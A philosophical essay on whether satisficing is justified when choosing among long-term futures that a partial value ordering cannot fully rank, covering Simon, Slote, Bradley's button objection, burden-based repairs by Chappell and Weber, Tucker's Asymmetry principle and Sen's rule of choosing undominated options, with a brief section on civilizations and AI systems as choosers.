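# Satisficing about the long-term future when some futures cannot be ranked

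## What it means to satisfice and what it means for an ordering to be partial

To satisfice is to choose an option because it reaches a threshold of "good enough", even if a better one is available. Economists and psychologists have mostly applied the idea to everyday decisions, such as selling a house, but it also applies to choices about humanity's long-term future. Some people who compare whole futures, spanning thousands or millions of years, argue that the present generation should aim for the best one within reach. One well-known argument of this sort concerns astronomical waste, the value lost if people use the resources of the reachable universe late or never.

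If some futures are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to others, there may be no best future to aim for. Whether it follows that a good enough future will do depends on what satisficing is and on what kinds of gaps an ordering of futures can have.

### Ending a search and turning down something better

Satisficing began as an account of limited search. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon criticized the "economic man" of standard theory, who assigns a definite value to every outcome and ranks all outcomes from worst to best. Simon saw no evidence that people facing complex choices perform such computations, or could. He proposed a scale with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might set $15,000 as an acceptable price and sell once an offer reaches it. A chess player stops searching after finding a good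 move. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but in two middle-game positions he tried, the search for a good move required examining fewer than 100. The threshold, which psychologists call an aspiration level, rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

Simon anticipated the objection that a seller who finds both $16,000 and $25,000 very satisfactory would still prefer $25,000. His first answer was that offers often come one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. If several acceptable offers arrive on the same day, the seller in his worked example takes the highest. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) later described satisficing as a concession to the amount of computation that optimizing requires, because a decision maker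 can find either the optimum for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one.

The philosopher David Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, calls satisficing a stopping rule. A satisficer walking down a cafeteria line takes the first meal that is tasty and nourishing enough. An optimizer might take the same meal, but only after weighing the chance and value of finding something better against the effort of looking further. The satisficer doesn't need those estimates. But Schmidtz finds it hard to see the point of picking a lower-ranked option when all the options are already in view and ranked.

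Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, observed that the economists' house seller does not accept a low bid while a higher bidder makes an equally firm offer. He went further and claimed that a person may rationally choose an option that is good enough over one they know to be better and available, out of a moderation that serves no further end. Michael Byron, in the *Introduction* to the collection *Satisficing and Maximizing*, illustrates this claim with someone who has both a Zinfandel and a Shiraz, prefers the Zinfandel at that moment, and opens the Shiraz because it is good enough. Byron finds this puzzling, since the preference presumably already reflects every reason the drinker has.

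The usual formal definition of satisficing does not distinguish Simon's version from Slote's. In the notation of *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson 2005), *A* is the menu of available options, *f*(*x*) is the value of option *x*, and θ(*A*) is a threshold no higher than the best value on the menu. A maximizer chooses an *x* with *f*(*x*) = max *f*(*A*), while a satisficer chooses any *x* with *f*(*x*) ≥ θ(*A*). The second formula is the same whether or not the chooser knew of the better options. This matters because Simon's defence of satisficing no longer applies once the chooser has found a better option and could take it just as easily, whereas Slote's still does.

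### Orderings with gaps

A betterness ordering is the relation "at least as good as" between outcomes. Future A is better than future B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A. They are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. The ordering is *transitive* if, whenever A is at least as good as B, A is also at least as good as every future that B equals or beats. It is *complete* if, for any two futures A and B, A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A.

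Length, weight and age order things completely, as Andersson and Herlitz point out in *Value Incommensurability*. Of any two sticks, one is longer or they are equally long. A partial ordering is still transitive but does not rank some pairs. Two futures in such a pair are called *unranked*, whatever the reason.

Two options can be ranked even if no common unit measures their value. Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, gives the example of spending a bonus on a new car or donating it to Oxfam. Perhaps no unit measures the value of both, but the donation may still be the morally better act. So even if nobody can put a number on a civilization, it does not follow that some civilizations are unranked. Chang also insists that things can be compared only in some respect. Here, futures are compared by how good they are overall.

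Simon discussed partial orderings in the same 1955 paper. He considered a person comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige, with no common scale for all four. He suggested setting a threshold for each and accepting any job that meets them all. He noted that this rule, unlike optimizing, does not require a complete ordering. That is probably the main reason satisficing looks like the natural response to futures that cannot be ranked.

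We can't be certain which future an action will lead to, so a betterness ordering must also apply to *prospects*. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. With a single value function, the standard way to evaluate a prospect is to multiply each outcome's value by its probability and add up the results. A partial ordering doesn't provide a single value function, so this method can't be applied directly.

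An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every available option, and *undominated* if no available option is better than it. Andersson and Herlitz illustrate the difference with a choice of fruit. Suppose a pear is better than an orange, while an apple is unranked with both. Then nothing is optimal, because neither the apple nor the pear is at least as good as the other. The apple and the pear are both undominated, but the orange is not, since the pear is better. Every optimal option is undominated, and under a complete ordering every undominated option is also optimal, so the distinction matters only when some options are unranked. The economist Amartya Sen, who calls undominated options "maximal", would allow a rational chooser to take any of them.

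### The small-improvement test

The standard way to tell whether two options are unranked or exactly equal is to improve one of them slightly. *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) applies this test to a choice of dessert. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream definitely improves the pie. If the two desserts had been equally tasty, the pie with cream would now taste better than the sorbet. But you may reasonably find that it doesn't, in which case the original pie was neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good.

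The same steps apply to futures. Suppose one future, Small, has ten billion people alive at a time for a million years, with long and exceptionally rich lives. Another, Large, has a trillion people alive at a time over the same period, with lives that are good but plainer. Suppose that neither seems better. Now add one happy week to every life in Small to get Small-plus, which is better than Small. If Small and Large were equally good, Small-plus would have to be better than Large, yet an extra week per life hardly seems enough to settle a comparison this large. Anyone who agrees has to conclude that Small and Large are unranked.

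Someone who judges futures by total welfare alone would reject the first step, because they can multiply the number of lives in each future by the welfare in each life and compare the totals. For them, an added week would break a tie.

The second case is also weaker for futures than for desserts. Chang chose taste because people have authority over what tastes better to them, so it is implausible that the sorbet is better without their knowing it. Nobody has that authority over the value of a million years of history. For choices of this kind, she replies that practical certainty is enough, and that people can sometimes be practically certain that neither option is better and that the two are not equal. But she grants that such certainty is harder to reach as the stakes rise. The stakes are about as high as they get with whole futures, so ignorance remains a serious rival explanation for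 our failure to rank them.

Philosophers who accept the result explain it in three main ways:

- **Incomparability.** No positive relation of value holds between the two options at all. Joseph Raz, who proposed the small-improvement test as the mark of this condition, took this view.
- **Parity.** Chang holds that the options do compare, by a fourth relation alongside "better", "worse" and "equally good", which she calls being "on a par".
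- **Vagueness.** John Broome's proposal, as Chang, in an earlier *Introduction* to the subject, reports it, is that "better than" has blurred edges, like "bald". In hard cases it is neither true nor false that one option is better.

The test alone is not enough to decide among them. Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the test is not enough to distinguish the first, incomparability, from the third, indeterminacy that comes from vague comparatives.

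Some philosophers deny that any pairs are unranked. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue in *The case for comparability* that every comparative expression in natural language obeys a principle of comparability, so that of any two things to which "good" applies, one is at least as good as the other. In a companion paper, *Consequences of comparability*, they conclude that there is almost always exactly one thing a person ought to do. If they are right, every undominated future is optimal, and anyone who wants to settle for less must defend that without appealing to unranked pairs.

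### Three futures on two scales

Representing a partial ordering with numbers requires more than one numerical scale. These scales are called the *admissible value functions*, and each one scores every future. One future is better than another if no scale scores it lower and at least one scores it higher. Two futures are equally good if every scale gives them the same score. They are unranked if one scale scores the first higher and another scores the second higher.

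Suppose only two scales are admissible. Both count the quality of lives and the number of people, but the first gives more weight to quality and the second to numbers. The scores are invented.

| Future | Scale 1 (favours quality) | Scale 2 (favours numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 | 4 |
| Small-plus | 9 | 5 |
| Large | 6 | 10 |

Small-plus is better than Small because it scores higher on both scales. Large is unranked with both Small and Small-plus because it scores lower than they do on the first scale and higher on the second. This is the pattern that the small-improvement test is meant to detect. None of the three futures is optimal, and only Small-plus and Large are undominated.

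The meaning of the two columns depends on what explains the gap. If the gap comes from vagueness, each column is one permissible way of making "better" precise. Andersson and Herlitz summarize a different analysis by Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which one option is better than another if reason requires everyone to prefer it, and two are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. On that analysis, each column is a permissible set of preferences, but the arithmetic is the same.

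Scores can be compared only within a column, because the unit of each scale is arbitrary. Adding across the rows gives 12, 14 and 16, which puts Large first. Multiplying every score on the first scale by ten doesn't change how that scale ranks the options, but the totals become 84, 95 and 70, which puts Small-plus first. Adding the columns assumes an exchange rate between the two scales, and the ordering is partial because there is no such rate. Small still comes out below Small-plus under any choice of positive weights.

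Prospects fit the same scheme if each scale ranks them by expected score. An even chance of Small or Large has an expected score of 7 on both scales. Replacing Small with Small-plus raises the expected score to 7.5 on both, so the second gamble is better. Neither gamble is ranked against Small-plus for certain, because Small-plus scores 9 on one scale and 5 on the other.

If we apply Simon's thresholds and set "good enough" at 4 or more on each scale, all three futures pass, including Small, which is worse than Small-plus. If we set it at 6 or more on each, only Large passes, and the rule excludes Small-plus even though no available future is better than it. Reaching a threshold and being undominated are therefore independent properties, so a defence of choosing by one is not by itself a defence of choosing by the other.

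The available options also matter a great deal. If they are only Small and Large, Small is undominated, and a chooser who takes it passes up nothing better. Once Small-plus is also available, a chooser who takes Small does pass up something better, even though Small and Large are still unranked. If the chooser stopped searching before finding Small-plus, the choice may be excusable on Simon's account. If the chooser knew about Small-plus and it was no harder to bring about, the choice can be excused only by something like Slote's claim.

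The question about the long-term future is then whether partiality permits someone to choose only between Small-plus and Large, or also to choose Small as good enough when Small-plus is available.

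## Satisficing as an account of right action: the case of the prevented better outcome

Slote made a parallel claim about morality in 1984, when he proposed *satisficing consequentialism* in a symposium with the philosopher Philip Pettit. Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. Traditionally they are also maximizers, who hold that an act is right only if no other available act has a better outcome. On Slote's view, an act can be right because its consequences are good enough, even if the agent could have produced better ones. If he is correct, someone who knowingly picks Small when Small-plus is available does nothing wrong, provided Small is good enough.

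### Slote's motives and Pettit's objection

Some of Slote's examples concern only the chooser's own welfare. A person who has had a good lunch may turn down a snack they would enjoy, because they are fine without it. Slote's moral example is a hotel manager who finds a poor family stranded outside with a broken-down car and offers them a free cabin. She picks the first cabin on her list that is in good repair and big enough for them, without checking whether a nicer one is empty. It would be odd to say that she acted wrongly. But this case is milder than Slote's thesis, because the manager stopped looking before she found a better cabin, and Simon's account of limited search already covers that.

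Slote also wanted to answer the *demandingness objection*, the complaint that maximizing consequentialism asks too much of people. Slater notes in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* that if everyone must always do the most good they can, going to the cinema or having a drink at the pub is wrong whenever the time or money could do more good elsewhere. Slote thought that a requirement to do enough good would fit common-sense morality better. It would also leave room for *supererogatory* acts, which go beyond what duty requires.

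The objection to maximizing applies even when maximizing would require little sacrifice. In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, Chappell imagines someone getting upset over a lost penny in Utopia. Extreme poverty may well justify extreme demands, but it is hard to believe that falling a penny short of perfection is intolerable in itself. This part of Slote's case probably transfers most easily to the long-term future, where even the options that fall short may be wonderful.

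Pettit accepted that people who don't know all their options may settle for one that is good enough. He objected to "unmotivated submaximization", his term for picking a worse option after identifying a better one that would require no greater sacrifice. If A is better than B, the agent has a reason to pick A. Pettit regarded it as irrational to see this and pick B anyway without an opposing reason. Two years later, as Tucker recounts in *How to Think About Satisficing*, Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan argued that a person might do the most good overall by developing a habit of aiming for what is good enough. That habit is a means to maximizing, so it doesn't support Slote's view.

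### Pressing the button

In 1993 the philosopher Tim Mulgan described a character, Achilles, who can magically lift any number of people out of poverty without sacrificing anything himself. Achilles picks a number that leaves some people poor and insists that the result is good enough. *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (Bradley 2006) goes further by considering agents who act to prevent a better outcome.

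The following case, with invented numbers, has the structure Bradley had in mind. A process already under way will give ten strangers 15 units of welfare each, for a total of 150. You can leave it alone or press a button that cuts each stranger's share to 10, for a total of 100. You gain nothing by pressing it. If a total of 100 is good enough, a theory that permits every act with a good enough outcome permits you to press the button, even though each stranger would get 50 percent more if you did nothing.

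Bradley formulated several versions of satisficing consequentialism to see whether any of them avoids this result. They differ in how they define "good enough":

| Version | What it requires here | Does it permit pressing the button? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold | A total of at least 100 | Yes, the total is 100 |
| Relative threshold | At least 60% of the best available total | Yes, 100 is 67% of 150 |
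| Threshold for each person | At least 10 units for every stranger | Yes, each has exactly 10 |
| Absolute threshold with a sacrifice clause | A total of at least 100, and every better option costs the agent something | No, but it does if pressing the button earns you 1 unit |

Raising the threshold only shrinks the loss that the theory permits. If the total has to reach 149, you may still press a button that destroys one unit for no reason. The permission disappears only when the threshold equals the best available total, which makes the theory maximizing consequentialism.

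The kind of threshold matters more when the stakes are large. With an absolute threshold of 100, it doesn't matter whether the agent prevented an outcome worth 150 or one worth a million. A relative threshold limits the proportion of value that an agent may give up, but not the amount. If Small's value is proportional to its population, an agent required to secure only 99% of that value would be permitted to press a button that removed a hundred million of its ten billion people at every moment of its history.

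The sacrifice clause is a more serious attempt to repair the view. In a reply to Mulgan, John Turri had suggested that a worse outcome counts as good enough only if the agent has a good reason to accept it, and avoiding a personal sacrifice is an obvious candidate. Bradley argued that adding personal sacrifice doesn't rescue the view. One version, which he based on a suggestion by Garrett Cullity, does rule out pressing the button for nothing, but Bradley and Slater both reject it because it permits selfish acts that are plainly wrong. Under the clause, it matters whether the better option requires any sacrifice from the agent, but not how much other people lose. You may therefore destroy 50 units of their welfare to gain one unit for yourself, as in the last row of the table.

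The same structure applies to killing. In Mulgan's best-known case, a trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. You could stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander called Bob so that he falls in front of it. If all the lives count equally, shooting Bob secures about 90% of the good that the sandbag would, which a relative threshold might well treat as enough. Maximizers also permit killing in some cases, but they can at least reply that it leads to the best outcome. A satisficer who permits shooting Bob has to defend it even though using the sandbag was better by the satisficer's own standard.

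Bradley concluded that satisficers still had to show that satisficing is necessary to solve some problem and that some version of it does not permit the gratuitous prevention of goodness.

### Limiting the burden instead of the outcome

Jason Rogers took up the second challenge in 2010. As Chappell describes it, his theory permits a suboptimal act only if the morally better alternatives would require more sacrifice from the agent. Pressing the button when you gain nothing by it is then wrong, because leaving it alone requires no sacrifice.

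Chappell regards Rogers's theory as complicated and prefers a different structure. According to Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, no fixed amount of good counts as enough. An agent does enough by doing the best they can within a limit on the burden that morality may impose. He measures that burden in willpower. Let *U*(*A*) be the value of the outcome of act *A*, *W*(*A*) the willpower it takes, and *X* the most willpower that morality can require of this agent in this situation. Then *A* is permissible if and only if

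*U*(*A*) ≥ *U*(*B*) for every available act *B* with *W*(*B*) ≤ max(*X*, *W*(*A*)).

An agent unwilling to go beyond *X* must do the most good that *X* allows, while one who chooses to go beyond it must do the most good possible for the willpower they actually spend.

Chappell uses two cases to explain why he measures demands by willpower rather than by money or welfare. In the first, you could save many lives by donating a large part of your savings, which you have never considered doing. In the second, you set up the same donation while sleepwalking, half got used to the idea in your dreams, and now only have to refrain from cancelling it. The financial cost is identical, but the second demand is much easier to meet. Exercise shows the reverse, since it can be good for a lazy person and still be hard to start.

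To avoid picking *X* arbitrarily, Chappell derives it from a theory of blame. *X* is how much willpower an agent must be ready to use for the general good to count as having adequate moral concern. A selfish person needs a lot of willpower to treat others decently, so their ceiling *X* is high. If they later become kinder and need only a quarter as much, *X* falls to a quarter of its former level.

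On this theory, pressing the button is normally wrong because leaving it alone takes no willpower. If you have a malicious urge to press it, *X* rises to cover the effort of resisting, because nobody with adequate moral concern would give in, so pressing it is still wrong. Apart from a few unusual cases that Chappell is willing to accept, his theory seems to meet Bradley's second challenge.

#### Slater's two objections

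Slater's first objection, from 2020, is that the theory is too strict with people who do more than they have to. Suppose you have no duty to take your mother to dinner, but you take her to your favourite restaurant. Her favourite would have produced slightly more happiness overall and taken no more willpower. Chappell's rule implies that you acted wrongly. Slater grants that someone committed to the theory could accept this as a minor wrong.

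His second objection, in the paper on satisficers and murder that he published in *Ergo* in 2023, is that the theory is also too permissive. The recipe has three options:

- **Do nothing.** This takes no effort and produces no good.
- **Help a little.** This takes 5 points of effort and produces 10 units of pleasure.
- **Help a lot.** This takes slightly more effort, say 6 points, and produces 10,000 units.

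If helping at all involves such a terrible sacrifice that nobody would blame you for doing nothing, then *X* is zero. Helping a little is permissible because no option that takes 5 points or less does more good, and the option at 6 points is never part of the comparison.

Slater builds a realistic example from a case by Joe Horton. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, or you can let your arms be crushed to save either one child or both. Chappell's rule correctly forbids saving only one. Now suppose the second child has a cold that you know you would catch, which makes saving both very slightly harder. The rule now permits you to leave the second child to die. Slater points out that the middle option could just as well involve a murder you could have avoided with a little more effort.

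He considers several amendments. One requires people who exceed *X* to do the most good they can at roughly the same level of effort. Suppose a donor finds it about equally hard to give anything from £50 to £99, but noticeably harder to give £100. If £50 saves one child and £100 saves two, the amended rule permits giving £99, saving one child and spending the other £49 on toys. If the donor must reconsider slightly greater efforts after each increase, the demands can grow without limit, which is what satisficing was meant to avoid.

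#### Weber's ratio

Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, objects to the ceiling itself. He argues that even trivial burdens can be too much to demand when they achieve almost nothing. Someone who stays in a comfortable chair on a rainy day instead of taking a spare bouquet to an elderly neighbour hardly deserves moral blame. Enormous burdens can also be obligatory. If the only way to avoid being run over by a train is to blow it up with all its passengers, you must let it hit you. Chappell ties the ceiling to blame, so he could try to raise it for the train and lower it for the flowers, but Weber doubts that Chappell's account leaves room for such adjustments.

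Weber's alternative compares the extra good with the extra burden. For a better and more burdensome act *a* and a less burdensome act *b*, he defines the burden-utility ratio as

BUR(*a*, *b*) = (goodness(*a*) − goodness(*b*)) / (burdens(*a*) − burdens(*b*)).

An act is permissible if every better alternative is more burdensome and none has a ratio of extra good to extra burden above some threshold. In Slater's recipe, the ratio for helping a lot rather than a little is (10,000 − 10) / (6 − 5) = 9,990, so helping a little is wrong on any sensible threshold. For the bouquet, the ratio might be close to 1, and the owner is permitted to stay at home.

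Slater had already discussed a similar ratio and given a counterexample. An agent can reach either the sandbag or the gun, with the same terrible physical burden, but she hates Bob so much that going to the sandbag would take vastly more willpower. Her hatred lowers the ratio and makes the murder permissible under the rule. Weber correctly replies that the rule Slater examined still included an absolute ceiling, but the hatred lowers the ratio with or without one. The case therefore seems to count against Weber's rule too, if psychological difficulty is a burden.

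The repairs proposed by Rogers, Chappell and Weber all excuse a suboptimal choice on the basis of the burden of doing better. If two options are equally burdensome, all three forbid choosing the worse one. They save satisficing from Bradley's objection by giving up the part of Slote's claim that Pettit found irrational.

### Tucker's defence of settling for less

Tucker thinks that defenders and critics of satisficing have partly been talking past each other, because there are two ways of knowingly choosing a suboptimal option. In *motivated submaximization*, the agent wants as much of some good as possible but accepts less because of a countervailing consideration. Tucker lists four that philosophers often accept:

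- every option has a better one above it, so there is no best option to choose;
- the agent has special ties to particular people, such as family;
- the best option would violate someone's rights;
- the agent is pursuing two incommensurable goods and has to accept less of one to get more of the other.

Tucker reserves the word *satisficing* for a narrower case, in which the agent knows all the options and how they rank, aims at a certain level of a good purely for its own sake, and picks a suboptimal option because it reaches that level. He finds that nearly all the arguments philosophers have given for satisficing support only motivated submaximization. He applies this to Slote's moderate person, who turns down the snack because they don't need it, by treating the lack of need as itself a countervailing consideration. Chappell instead reads Slote as defending the radical view.

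The entry about incommensurable goods matters most for the choice between whole futures. There, "suboptimal" means suboptimal with respect to a particular aim. For someone who cares about both the quality of lives and the number of people, Small-plus is suboptimal only in numbers and Large only in quality, so the two aims can explain choosing either. They don't explain why anyone may choose Small when Small-plus is available, because lives in Small are slightly shorter and there are no more of them.

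Defending a choice like that requires satisficing in Tucker's narrow sense, which he tries to protect from the usual objections. Critics such as Pettit argue that there is always some reason to choose a better option over a worse one, and that an agent with such a reason may choose the worse option only with a countervailing consideration. Tucker accepts the first claim and rejects the second. He holds that some reasons *require* a choice, meaning that it is inappropriate to ignore them without a countervailing consideration, while others merely *justify* it. Under his principle of *Asymmetry*, an improvement on a bad option both justifies and requires choosing the better one, but an improvement on an option that is already good enough only justifies it.

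Tucker imagines a person who can have a life with 9,000,000 units of well-being or one with 9,000,001. Under Asymmetry, the extra unit is a reason to take the better life, but the person may decline it. Bradley would object that there is no reason to turn down the better life. Tucker answers that the nine million units are a very strong reason to choose the slightly worse life, and that a reason to choose one option is also a reason to turn down the others. He doesn't count this reason against the better life as a countervailing consideration, because the better life also contains those nine million units, and they are a reason to choose it too.

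This gives the satisficer a coherent position, but it is less convincing when applied to the button. Tucker's example concerns a person's own life, and he stipulates that an option is good enough if the agent flourishes in it. If Asymmetry also applied to other people's welfare, and 10 units were enough for a stranger to flourish, it would justify cutting each stranger from 15 units to 10. Most people who think pressing the button is wrong would take that as evidence against extending Asymmetry so far. A satisficer could perhaps restrict the principle to the chooser's own welfare, but then it would be little help to someone choosing a future for billions of others.

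Tucker claims only a stalemate. He thinks that the main objections fail and that nobody has yet given a good argument that satisficing, in his sense, can be appropriate.

### Less blame, the same reasons

Bradley also challenged defenders of satisficing to show that it solves a problem. The obvious candidate is demandingness, but Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, argues that satisficing consequentialism is not inherently less demanding than maximizing consequentialism.

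Whether relaxing a theory's requirements makes it less demanding depends on what makes a theory demanding. On what Case calls the requirements view, a theory is as demanding as its requirements are burdensome, so relaxing them does make it less demanding. Case prefers the reasons view, on which a theory is demanding if it implies that people have most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things. He draws an analogy with an onerous law that everyone considers useless but nobody has bothered to repeal. The law is strict, but it would be strange to worry about how much it demands if it gives nobody a reason to do anything.

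Satisficing does not change these reasons. Case imagines Sally, who can buy Susan one of two birthday presents at the same price but has no duty to buy either. One would give Susan 25 more units of pleasure, and a satisficer agrees with a maximizer that it is better by exactly that much. A satisficer may likewise hold that a rich person is not obliged to give away most of their income but still has most reason to do so. Case concludes that satisficing makes morality less demanding only with extra assumptions, for instance that blame is fitting for wrong acts and that exposure to blame is part of what makes morality demanding.

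Chappell accepts something like those assumptions. He offers satisficing as an account of obligation, meaning what people must do to avoid deserving blame, and combines it with a maximizing account of what they have most reason to do. On his view, a person who does a decent but suboptimal amount of good is blameless, though they still had most reason to do better.

People who ask which future humanity should aim for usually want to know which one there is most reason to bring about. Chappell's satisficing doesn't answer that question. On this account, a generation that settles for Small could be blameless, but it would still have most reason to choose Small-plus.

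### Civilizations and machines as choosers

This debate is mostly about individuals deciding what to do with their own money and effort. Applying it to a civilization or a machine choosing between whole futures is an extrapolation, and some motives for satisficing carry over to that case better than others.

Relief from personal sacrifice only partly justifies satisficing about the long-term future. A generation can bear burdens for later ones by consuming less or postponing things it wants, and a satisficer could reasonably say that there is a limit to what it owes. But that limit doesn't permit choosing the worse of two futures that require the same sacrifice from the present. If Small-plus is no harder to bring about than Small, Rogers, Chappell and Weber would all presumably require Small-plus.

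This motive may not apply to machines at all. If an AI system needs no willpower to do anything, *W*(*A*) is zero for every act, and Chappell's formula requires the act with the best outcome. Chappell does not discuss machines, but he accepts the corresponding result for people. In his example, Adam has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions, and he can save either his best friend or five strangers. Chappell says that if saving the strangers is best, Adam must do it, even though he will be devastated when the pill wears off. If blame makes no sense for a machine, Chappell's ceiling has no basis, and his theory still gives the machine no permission to do less than the best. Engineers who want AI systems to satisfice need a different reason, such as the risk that the system's measure of value is wrong.

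Contentment is harder to judge. Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, finds the absolute form of satisficing very attractive when the values at stake are subjective, as they are for the person who has had a good lunch. But he warns that a formal principle can be plausible for one set of values and not for another. For example, he finds Nietzsche's idea that society should maximize the excellence of its most excellent members at least intelligible, but says nobody would want to maximize the happiness of the happiest. The appeal of a good enough future may also depend on whether its value lies in people being satisfied or in something like knowledge and achievement. Another difference is that the diner turns down their own snack, whereas a generation that settles for Small turns down an extra week of life on behalf of people who have had no say.

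Simon's defence of satisficing, which appeals to the difficulty of searching, applies to both kinds of chooser because no civilization or computer could list all the possible futures, let alone evaluate them. But it covers only the better futures that the chooser hasn't found. Respect for rights also applies, since a civilization might refuse a better future because the only way to reach it involves mass killing. That refusal would be motivated submaximization, and it would not support settling for less where nobody's rights are at stake.

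Philosophers of religion have already considered a chooser without human limits. According to Tucker (2021), in *Full Goodness and Divine Satisficing*, no one expects God's ethics to have a satisficing structure, which would make it rational to choose the good enough over the better without a countervailing consideration. God, as usually conceived, knows every option and acts without effort, so neither the effort of searching nor limited willpower can explain why he would settle for less. The more a future AI system resembled such a chooser, the more a defence of its satisficing would have to rest on something like Asymmetry.

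Gaps in the ordering don't depend on the chooser's psychology, so this motive for satisficing also applies to civilizations and machines. It also avoids Bradley's objection, which applies only when the prevented outcome is better than the one the agent brings about. Suppose history is heading for Large and someone diverts it to Small-plus. The prevented future has a hundred times as many people but isn't better, and Small-plus is undominated. If they instead divert history from Small-plus to Small, they prevent a better outcome, as in Bradley's button case, and the objection applies.

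## Choosing when no option is best: Buridan's ass and Sen's rule

Diverting history from Large to Small-plus doesn't prevent a better future, but that alone doesn't make it a reasonable choice. Many theories of rational choice require people to do what is best, and neither of these futures is best. If a rational choice had to be optimal, a generation facing the two would have no justified choice. Sen has long argued for a weaker rule, which lets a chooser take any undominated option, even if it isn't optimal.

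### The two haystacks

In the story of Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey stands between two haystacks, cannot decide which to eat, and starves. People usually tell it as a story about indifference. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen found this the less interesting version. If the donkey is indifferent, each stack is at least as good as the other, so both are optimal and it loses nothing by picking either.

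On Sen's preferred reading, the donkey cannot rank the haystacks. Both haystacks, *x* and *y*, are better than starving, *z*, but neither is at least as good as the other. No option is optimal, so a donkey that insists on an optimal option never eats. Sen uses "maximization" to mean choosing an undominated option, which need not be the best one. In *Optimization and Beyond*, Jitendranath (2024) quotes and then disputes Sen's conclusion that maximization can save your life and that "only an ass will wait for optimization".

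Let *S* be the menu of available options. The two sets that Sen contrasts are:

- the optimal set, *B*(*S*) = {*x* in *S* : *x* is at least as good as every *y* in *S*};
- the undominated set, *M*(*S*) = {*x* in *S* : no *y* in *S* is better than *x*}.

For the donkey, *B*(*S*) is empty, while *M*(*S*) contains both haystacks but not starvation.

The undominated set always contains the optimal set, and if the ordering is transitive, the two differ only when nothing is optimal. Suppose *b* is optimal and *m* is undominated. Then *b* is at least as good as *m* but not better, so *m* is at least as good as *b*. By transitivity, *m* is at least as good as everything else, so it is also optimal.

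Sen also proved that a finite menu always has an undominated option, as long as no chain of "better than" comparisons leads back to where it started. You can find one by starting with any option and repeatedly switching to a better one. You can never return to an earlier option, so you must eventually reach one that no other option is better than. This works however many pairs are unranked.

It is also a theorem that someone who follows the rule chooses as if they were optimizing with a different ranking, in which unranked pairs are ties. Treating the haystacks as equally good is enough to get the donkey to eat. But a case with three futures shows that these ties can't be taken literally.

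### A future with an avoidable flaw

Let A be a future in which a small population lives very well, and B one in which a far larger population lives less well. A and B are unranked. A-minus is the same as A except that people never get rid of a painful hereditary disease, although they could do so without giving anything up. A is clearly better than A-minus, but B is unranked with A-minus too, because one disease isn't enough to make B the better future. Likewise, Small-plus is better than Small, and Large is unranked with both.

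Suppose a satisficer considers all three good enough.

| Available futures | Sen's rule permits | The satisficer permits |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, A-minus | A, B | A, B, A-minus |
| A, A-minus | A | A, A-minus |
| A, B | A, B | A, B |
| B, A-minus | B, A-minus | B, A-minus |

Sen's rule forbids choosing A-minus whenever A is available, because A-minus is worse than A. This holds even when B is also available and cannot be ranked against A-minus. Bradley's objection about preventing better outcomes therefore applies to satisficing but not to Sen's rule.

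In the last row, A is gone and A-minus becomes permissible, although A-minus hasn't changed. This is reasonable if the cure turns out to be impossible, but not if the chooser destroyed the research to shorten the menu, because that person chose A-minus while A was still available. Swapping A for B and later B for A-minus is a harder case, since each swap looks permissible by itself.

The example also shows why the ties are only "as if" ties. If A and B were equally good, and B and A-minus were equally good, then A and A-minus would have to be equally good, but they are not.

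Sen notes that when the ordering is transitive, the undominated set contains exactly the options that are best under at least one compatible complete ordering. A complete ordering is compatible if it keeps every comparison the partial ordering makes and fills in the rest. Here it must put A above A-minus, but it can put B above both, below both, between them, or level with either one. Of these five orderings, A is at the top in four and B in two, counting the one where they tie. A-minus is never at the top. So someone who picks B can point to a way of settling the open comparisons that makes B best, but no way of settling them makes A-minus best.

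### Gaps that more thought might close

In *Reason and Justice*, a lecture to the Royal Institute of Philosophy, Sen (2016) separates two kinds of incompleteness. The *assertive* kind is a conclusion of finished reasoning. Sen imagines Ashraf, an opponent of terrorism who can stop only one of two attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may think it through as far as anyone could and still conclude that neither rescue is at least as good as the other.

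Many people will feel sure that the thousand lives matter more. Sen's point is only that Ashraf has left no question unanswered. Ashraf denies that saving Nineveh is at least as good as saving the thousand, and also denies the reverse. Ashraf can still rank many other pairs, and would let Nineveh fall rather than the whole of Syria.

*Tentative* incompleteness is a gap that more information or reflection might close. In the lecture, Sen treats the donkey's case as tentative, since one haystack was very likely larger or more luscious but the donkey couldn't tell which. Advising it to find out would evade the question of what it should do now. Sen adds that in practice we cannot close some gaps in our information, and that most choices depend on future consequences we have to guess.

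Both kinds of gap permit the same choices when the decision must be made now. If it can wait, waiting may reveal which option is better when the gap is tentative, but not when it is assertive. The donkey starves if it waits, but a generation choosing between A and B may have waiting as a third option. If postponing the choice and learning more is better than committing to either future, then both A and B are dominated. Ignorance remains a serious explanation for our failure to rank whole futures, so checking whether waiting is better probably matters more for futures than for haystacks.

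### How a satisficer's choices differ

Sen's rule resembles satisficing in that it lets people choose an option that isn't optimal, but nothing in his argument makes "good enough" a reason to choose A-minus over A. He says explicitly that he is not excusing laziness about values, and that people should still try to rank every pair they can.

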